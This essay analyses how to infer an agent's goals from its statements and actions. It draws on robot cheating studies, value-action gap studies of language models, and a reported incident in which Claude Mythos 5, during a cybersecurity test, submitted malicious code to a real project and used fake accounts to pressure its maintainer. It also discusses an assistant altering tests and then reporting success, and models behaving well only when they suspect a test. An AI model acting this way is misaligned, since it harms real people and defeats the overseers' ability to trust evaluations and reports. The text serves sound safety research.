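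Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any rude behaviour would have the same effect. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a robot. In two of the rounds it lost, the robot did one of four things, depending on the group: it cheated by changing its gesture and announcing a win, swore, insulted the player or, as a comparison, stretched its hand. In the cheating group, 35 per cent of everything people said to the robot came in those two rounds, compared with 15 per cent for insults, 10 per cent for swearing and 7 per cent for stretching. Two rounds out of 30 is also 7 per cent, so people who saw the robot stretch talked no more than usual. After the game, only the cheating group described the robot as having beliefs, desires or intentions significantly more often than the stretching group did, but the differences between cheating and the two kinds of rudeness were not significant.

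The robot in this experiment had no goal of its own. An experimenter in another room controlled it, following a script that specified when to cheat. Players who inferred that the robot wanted to win had a sensible but false explanation for its moves. They would have done better to assign some probability to the possibility that a person was controlling it to see how they reacted.

People sometimes treat a robot's false statements as lies rather than mistakes. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes a study in which a robot called Robovie misreported how many items 40 students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65 per cent held it at least somewhat morally accountable for lying. People may more readily interpret a false statement as deliberate when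 it costs them money, even though a faulty counter would have produced the same words.

Cheating also lowers people's trust in a robot about as much as their trust in a person. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) analysed the answers of 179 people who watched videos of the board game Battleship. In one video, one player, a man or a humanoid robot, played honestly. In the other, the same player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called a hit a miss. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

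| Rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Trust fell by 3.5 points for the human and 3.3 for the robot. Cheating made the human seem a little less intelligent and the robot a little more so, perhaps because viewers did not expect a robot to be capable of it. Perceived intentionality rose less for the robot, but this difference could be due to chance. Because cheating involved both moving a ship and making a false statement, the ratings cannot show which mattered more.

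### Whose deception it is

A robot's false statement can serve the aims of the company that made it. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) asked 498 people to read about one of three kinds of deception. The robot either misrepresented something in the outside world, hid an ability or state, or appeared to have one it lacked. People rated hiding an ability or state as the most deceptive and approved of it least. They rated the other two as about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of the robot that misrepresented the outside world. Those who read about the robot that hid an ability or state often said that others, such as its designers, were also involved in the deception.

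An observer may sometimes need to model two agents, the robot that moves and the person who wrote its sentences. Suppose a shop owner has noticed that customers stay longer when they hear "I am going to the storeroom to find your size," and so has the robot say it to every waiting customer. The sentence is quite good evidence that the owner wants customers to wait, but no evidence of the robot's goal.

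In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose robots that give small, seemingly involuntary nonverbal signs when they deceive someone, so that people have a chance to notice. In humans, such signs are weak evidence of deception. One review they cite found that only a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable, and even those effects may fade. These signs are informative in people because people cannot fully control them, but a robot's designers decide when it will show nervousness. Fidgeting would reveal deception if the robot did it whenever it said something false, but not if it did it at random, and an observer cannot tell which is happening from how natural the fidgeting looks.

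Esposito and colleagues report that a robot that moves conspicuously towards the wrong target misleads people at first, but less so once they have adapted to it. Subtle or changing movements keep people uncertain for longer. The researchers also report that people judged deceptive actions in games as deliberate but verbal deception as unintentional, which agrees with the results on false claims and changed gestures.

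Whether a false statement came from a robot's software or from a fault in one machine also affects how much an observer should trust other robots. In the earlier calculation, the probability that a robot was honest fell from 0.9 to 0.22 after it said "dock" and took three steps towards the storeroom. Suppose a second robot of the same model announces its destination. If a loose wire made the first robot careless, the second is still honest with probability 0.9, and its statement favours the destination it names by 19 to 1. If honesty depends on software that both robots share, the second robot's probability is also 0.22, and its statement favours that destination by only 1.55 to 1. An observer who thinks the two explanations equally likely should use odds of about 3.5 to 1. One robot's false statement can therefore be much stronger evidence about other robots that run the same program than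 a person's lie is about what a stranger will say.

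## What language models say they aim at and what they do

A language model is a program trained to continue text. The same network produces its statements about itself, its answers, its code and the commands it sends to other programs. An engineer can check whether the corridor robot's speech program reads from its planner, but a language model has no separate speech program to check.

A language model's fluency makes its statements about its goals weak evidence. The model has learned from a vast amount of writing in which people explain their goals, and most developers then train it to present itself as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It will therefore give a sensible account of its aims whether or not that account fits its conduct. If a model says "I aim to be helpful" with probability 0.99 when that is its goal and 0.9 when it has some other goal, the statement is only 1.1 times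 as likely to come from a model that aims to be helpful as from one that doesn't.

A model's actions are harder to identify than a robot's, because in a conversation everything it does is text. "I would never help a burglar" is clearly a statement. If someone asks the model to choose what a character in a burglary should do, its choice could count as an action or as another statement. Researchers draw the line between words and actions in different places, so they are not all measuring the same gap between the two.

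### Choosing between descriptions

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions and then gave them concrete cases of each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 said yes when asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the concrete cases, it chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve when doing so would hit two people.

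The researchers put each general question in ten wordings and counted how often the model endorsed the principle. They then counted how often its choices in the concrete cases followed that principle, and took the difference:

deviation = |P(principle | concrete cases) − P(principle | general question)|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's deviation was zero on one question about fairness, and GPT-4.1's was 1, a complete reversal, on one about risk. A model can have a deviation of 0.37 and still usually follow its principles, for example if it endorses a principle every time and follows it in 63 per cent of cases.

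Some of these deviations are not contradictions. Someone who says they would sacrifice one person to save five hasn't said whether they would sacrifice two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which asks for an opinion about people, not the model's own aim. GPT-4.1 said that they do. It chose the more attractive of two women when told it was Peter, and the richer of two men when told it was Kate. When asked to justify Kate's choice, it talked about compatibility and didn't mention gender, although only the characters' gender had been changed. This is a single example, but it shows that a model's explanation of a choice can leave out the factor that changed it.

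Gu and colleagues also warn that anyone who repeats the test on a chat website should start a new conversation for each question, because models often adjust later choices to fit what they said earlier. A model's input includes everything earlier in the conversation, so stating a principle can make its later choices more consistent with that principle. Those choices are then worse evidence of what the model would do for someone who had never asked about its principles.

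Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used a much larger set of questions. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 situations. For each situation and each of 56 values, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, 14,784 actions in all. For example, the action expressing social power in health care was to decide which doctors one's family should see and make sure everyone complied. The researchers asked seven models how much they agreed with each value in each situation, and separately asked them to choose between the two actions.

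Agreement between the two answers, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, both older OpenAI models. These scores overstate the gap. GPT-4o-mini's two answers conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15 per cent. Its score is low because F1 leaves out the cases in which the model endorsed a value and picked the matching action, which were the great majority.

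Calculating from the two figures gives about 5,500 cases in which GPT-4o-mini endorsed a value in both answers and about 740 in which it rejected the value in both. A stated rejection therefore favoured the action against the value by at least 5 to 1, while a stated endorsement favoured the action consistent with it by only about 2 to 1. In Duffy and Feltovich's Prisoner's Dilemma, players' announcements of defection were also better evidence of what they did than their promises to cooperate.

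Errors in the descriptions may also explain some of the conflicts. People from the relevant countries checked a sample for Shen and colleagues and judged 88 per cent of the actions correct. If the rest did not express the intended value, even a perfectly consistent model would appear to contradict itself.

In both studies an "action" is the choice of one written option over another, which I don't think counts as an action. A step to the right is evidence of the corridor robot's goal because it brings the robot closer to one place and further from another. A language model has no family and no doctor to choose. Its choice changes only the letter on the screen, so we can't use a model of planning to work out which option would serve which goal. The studies compare general statements with specific ones. This comparison is useful because people also describe themselves differently in general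 and in particular, but it doesn't show what the models would do.

An email, a command that deletes a file and a refusal to answer are all text, and each changes what happens next, so the problem is not that the choice is text.

### When a model may decline to choose

Gu and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but left it out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how much neutral answers matter in *Mind the Gap*. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They derived each model's stated ranking by asking it which value in each of many pairs was more important, and its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas that set the values against one another.

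They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values. Suppose there are three, and a model ranks truthfulness first, privacy second and creativity third in its statements, but swaps the first two in its choices. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

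When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlations varied widely. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when stating their values, but still made them choose in the dilemmas. The correlations were much higher, with ρ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

Suppose, for example, that a model firmly prefers one value in four comparisons out of ten and has no preference in the other six. If it must always choose, its words and choices will agree in the four firm cases and, by chance, in about three of the others, which leaves an apparent gap of about 30 per cent. If the model may decline to state a preference, the researchers compare only the four firm cases and the gap disappears, though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, in the surveys about spending, asking people how certain they were closed nearly all of the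 gap.

Letting models decline in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlations instead, many of them to about zero or below. Some models took the neutral option in nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero in this version is therefore no evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

The forced choices are more relevant if the model will have to act at once, as when it controls a car. If it could ask its user or refuse, a forced choice may produce a preference that the model would never act on.

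Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking of values by putting that ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. The results were inconsistent, and the Claude models' choices matched their stated rankings less well than before. An observer therefore should not assume that a model will follow its stated priorities just because they are in its instructions. A list of 16 values may be too long to guide a choice, since earlier work had more success with three.

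### Making models do the work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that studies like Gu and colleagues' never make a model face the consequences of its choice. In their experiments, 20 models from ten companies chose between two tasks and then had to perform the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

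| Choice | Choices per model | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| A task or the same task at twice the length | 900 | Completed it |
| Two questions of the kind people ask on the website Quora | 900 | Answered one |
| Two pieces of professional work from different industries | 720 | Began one, without knowing that the researchers would stop it after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) |

To turn choices into preferences, Wang and colleagues gave each option a score and used a formula from chess ratings:

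P(chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

This is the Boltzmann policy for two actions, with a different scale. A model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question are typically about 600 points apart, so it picks the favourite over the least favourite 97 per cent of the time.

The models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions scored 310 points lower, so all else being equal, a model would pick one about one time in seven. An observer who checked only whether the model's answers were true would miss this, because the model avoids the question without saying anything false.

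The experiments also included "leisure" questions, which the researchers built from what models wrote when they were free to write anything. Nearly every model preferred these to questions that people had asked. However, a language model helped write the leisure questions, and the models preferred well-written questions in general, so they may have preferred the leisure questions partly for their prose.

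The apparent aversion to tedium could also come from training to avoid errors. The tedious tasks had right and wrong answers, while the creative ones did not. A model trained to avoid errors would therefore have a reason to convert 80 temperatures instead of 160, but not to limit its metaphors. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the revealed goal again depends on what the observer assumes about the planning behind them.

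Wang and colleagues compare their method to experiments in which economists pay people according to their choices, but the comparison is imperfect. Money makes people choose carefully because they want it, whereas nobody has shown that a long list of temperatures deters a language model. Even so, the choices in this study are more plausibly actions than those in the earlier studies, because they determine which question gets answered and which work gets done, and a goal could be about either.

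In the study, 20 models each wrote 20 essays on any topic, and 84 per cent of the essays were contemplative, with themes such as silence and stillness. When the models had free time and software tools, their activities varied. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. This contrast is suggestive, but the study doesn't measure a gap between words and actions, because the researchers did not ask the models what tasks they liked when no work would follow.

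### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

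UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no harm outside the test.

The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

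When the model says "this would harm real people", it states a belief, as it would by saying "the storeroom is on the right". The statement is compatible with any goal, so it is not a claim to care about people, although it is easily read as one that the attack disproves. It conflicts with the attack only if the model also aims to avoid harming people and held the same belief during the attack.

There is some reason to doubt that Mythos 5 held the same belief. Like similar models, it writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in that reasoning it frequently concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when the institute first disclosed the incident in August, it was unsure at what point the model had understood that its actions were real.

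A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a model is scrupulous, meaning that it attacks only people it takes to be simulated, and a 0.2 probability that it is ruthless, meaning that it attacks whether or not it takes them to be simulated. Either kind takes its targets to be simulated 30 per cent of the time, and attacks half the time when nothing holds it back. The probability that the model is scrupulous and attacks is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, and the probability that it is ruthless and attacks is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. After seeing an attack, the observer would therefore be slightly inclined to think that the model is scrupulous and mistaken.

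A model may also attack in a situation where, asked separately, it says that real people would be harmed. If a model that gives this answer believes its targets are simulated only 5 per cent of the time when it acts, the figures are 0.02 for an innocent mistake and 0.10 for ruthlessness, so the observer should favour ruthlessness by 5 to 1. Many of the attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues report were of this kind. They are evidence against an innocent mistake, unless the model's belief when it acted differed from its belief when it answered.

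Järviniemi and colleagues add that the model had invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. A person who badly wants to do something may similarly find a poor argument that it is harmless. The written reasoning could have caused the attack, or a tendency to attack could have produced the reasoning, and the text alone doesn't show which.

### What a contradiction can prove

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind had already described the general difficulty. They consider methods for detecting strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give people a false belief in order to bring something about. Testing such a method requires examples known to be deceptive or honest, and they argue that hardly any exist.

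They call actions that contradict an agent's professed beliefs the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. A model that only converses may contradict itself, but it takes no action that would show which statement it believes. When a model writes software or uses tools, an observer can also compare what it does with what it says.

Even then, the observer has to infer the belief and the goal together, as with the student looking for a food truck. This is easier with an animal, because most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, so the observer already knows roughly what the goal is. A fox that digs beside a log probably believes there is food there. But researchers disagree about which goals a language model has, if any, and its beliefs can change with the prompt, so many combinations of belief and goal fit the same contradiction.

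A programming assistant might alter the tests so that any code would pass, then report that its code passes every test. It may want the user to think the work is finished. It may have taken "make the tests pass" literally and see nothing false in its report. Or its training may have rewarded passing tests so often that it alters them by reflex, without any expectation about what the user will think. Altering the tests and then reporting success shows that the assistant either misunderstood the request or didn't do honest work, but it doesn't show that the assistant meant to deceive the user.

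Smith and colleagues illustrate the reflex with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably not tracking what the owner believes. A researcher could check the programming assistant in the same way, by telling it that the user will run the original tests. Altering the tests would then no longer fool the user, so a strategic deceiver should stop, while an assistant acting by reflex should carry on.

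Fiction also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one benchmark, a model plays a guard who knows about a security breach and has to answer a president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and described the guard's posture and steady gaze as a novelist might. The benchmark counts this as a lie, but the model may have been writing a story for a reader who knew it was one. When Smith and colleagues told the model to stop role-playing after prompts like this, it almost always identified itself as Google's model again. When they instead told Gemini at the start that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think this prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were sincere.

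Researchers can look for an explicit plan to deceive in a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence for current models. But the reasoning does not always reflect what produced the behaviour, and a more capable model might not write such plans down.

Courts convict fraudsters even though the evidence doesn't fully determine people's beliefs and goals either, but people's beliefs are more stable than models' and their motives are more familiar. Researchers have a different advantage with models, because they can run one repeatedly from the same point and change a single detail each time. Smith and colleagues recommend doing this, but they warn that a new detail may change what the model believes or start a new role, as well as changing the incentive to deceive.

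Their argument shows that one contradiction is a poor basis for labelling a model deceptive. But to decide whether to check the programming assistant's next report, a user only needs to know how often its reports are false, whatever the reason.

### Acting for an observer

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects a tester to be watching. Its actions can then mislead the tester about its goals, just as its statements can. A thief has to take a detour to leave a false trail, but a model may need no extra effort, since behaving well for the length of a test can be as easy as claiming to behave well.

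Suppose an observer wants to tell a sound model, which always behaves well, from a test-wise model, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If the test-wise model never suspects a test, each clean run, meaning one with no misbehaviour, favours the sound model by 2 to 1, and 20 clean runs favour it by about a million to one. If the test-wise model suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs, it behaves well with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and 20 clean runs favour the sound model by only 2.8 to 1. If it always suspects a test, it behaves well in every run, just as the sound model does, so clean runs provide no evidence of soundness.

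Models can often recognise artificial situations. Smith and colleagues asked several of Google's models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use, and most judged the prompts from the deception benchmark much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher when asked who had probably written the benchmark prompts. The question may have prompted that suspicion, so the answer does not show that the model was considering who wrote the prompt while it played the guard.

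Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked partly because it had concluded that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. I think they are right, because a model that readily concludes, on bad grounds, that people are simulated could do the same outside a test. Combined with a willingness to attack targets it believes are simulated, that tendency is dangerous whatever the model's goal.

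Newer models behaved better in the replayed situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If training changed what the models aim at, the improvement should last as the researchers remove the signs of a test, but if the models were just more aware of being tested, the improvement should shrink.

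Wang and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a threat to their experiments on task preferences, because the model has no obvious way to tell whether it should prefer tasks about metaphors or tasks about temperatures. This is convincing for most of their comparisons, but less so for the models' strong aversion to obscene questions, where the respectable choice is easy to guess.

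### Whether there is a stable goal to find

A language model's words and actions may disagree because it has no lasting goal for either to reveal. On this view, each prompt triggers the response that best fits it, and "stated goal" and "revealed goal" are names for two sets of responses.

Several of the findings fit this view. Small changes in a prompt altered GPT-4.1's choices, and many models took a neutral option as soon as they had one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, some models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. An observer can detect this by swapping the order. Suppose one model likes metaphors and picks them with probability 0.8 in either position, while another has no tastes and picks the first option with probability 0.8. The model that likes metaphors picks them in both orders with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the other does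 so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Choosing the metaphors in both orders therefore favours a real preference by 4 to 1. Asking twice with the metaphors first would not distinguish the models, because each would pick them both times with probability 0.64.

Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and corrected for it in their scores, and clear preferences remained. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can represent. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67. When the researchers left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions and to −0.25 on the professional tasks, where it was too weak to distinguish from no relationship.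 Mahajan and colleagues also found some support for a link between capability and consistency. When models could decline to state a preference but had to choose in the dilemmas, the rankings from their statements and their choices matched more closely in the more capable models.

The strong form of the view, that there is nothing stable to find, therefore looks wrong for capable models. But a stable preference is not necessarily a goal. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose, so a habit of picking the first option would count as one. A model with a goal plans for an outcome, so it should also change its methods when something gets in the way.

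Mythos 5's conduct in its worst run looks more like that. Creating fake accounts to put pressure on a maintainer makes sense as a step towards getting the code accepted, and is hard to explain as a series of unrelated responses. But the aim that best explains it is the one the testers had set, to retrieve the protected data. A model may pursue a goal persistently throughout a task and then take up a different one in the next conversation.

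How strongly a model's stated goal indicates its goal in a later task depends on how often the goal carries over. Suppose a model in an interview names its current goal with probability 0.95 and the only alternative with probability 0.05. If it always keeps the same goal for its next task, the likelihood ratio in favour of the named goal is 19 to 1. Now suppose that half the time the new task gives it one of the two goals at random. The goal in the task then matches the goal in the interview with probability 0.75. The probability of the same statement is 0.725 if the model has the named goal in the task and 0.275 if it has the other. The ratio falls to 2.6 to 1 without any dishonesty or any mistake by the model about its own goal. If every task sets the goal independently of the earlier one, the ratio is 1 to 1.

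An observer who wants to know what a model will do in a task should therefore ask it during that task and watch how it behaves when the situation changes. An answer from a separate conversation is useful only to the extent that the model keeps the same goal in the task, and researchers have to measure that for each model. Asking during the task may change what the model does next, because the question becomes part of its input. Researchers can avoid this by copying the task before asking, then questioning the model in one copy and letting the other continue undisturbed.
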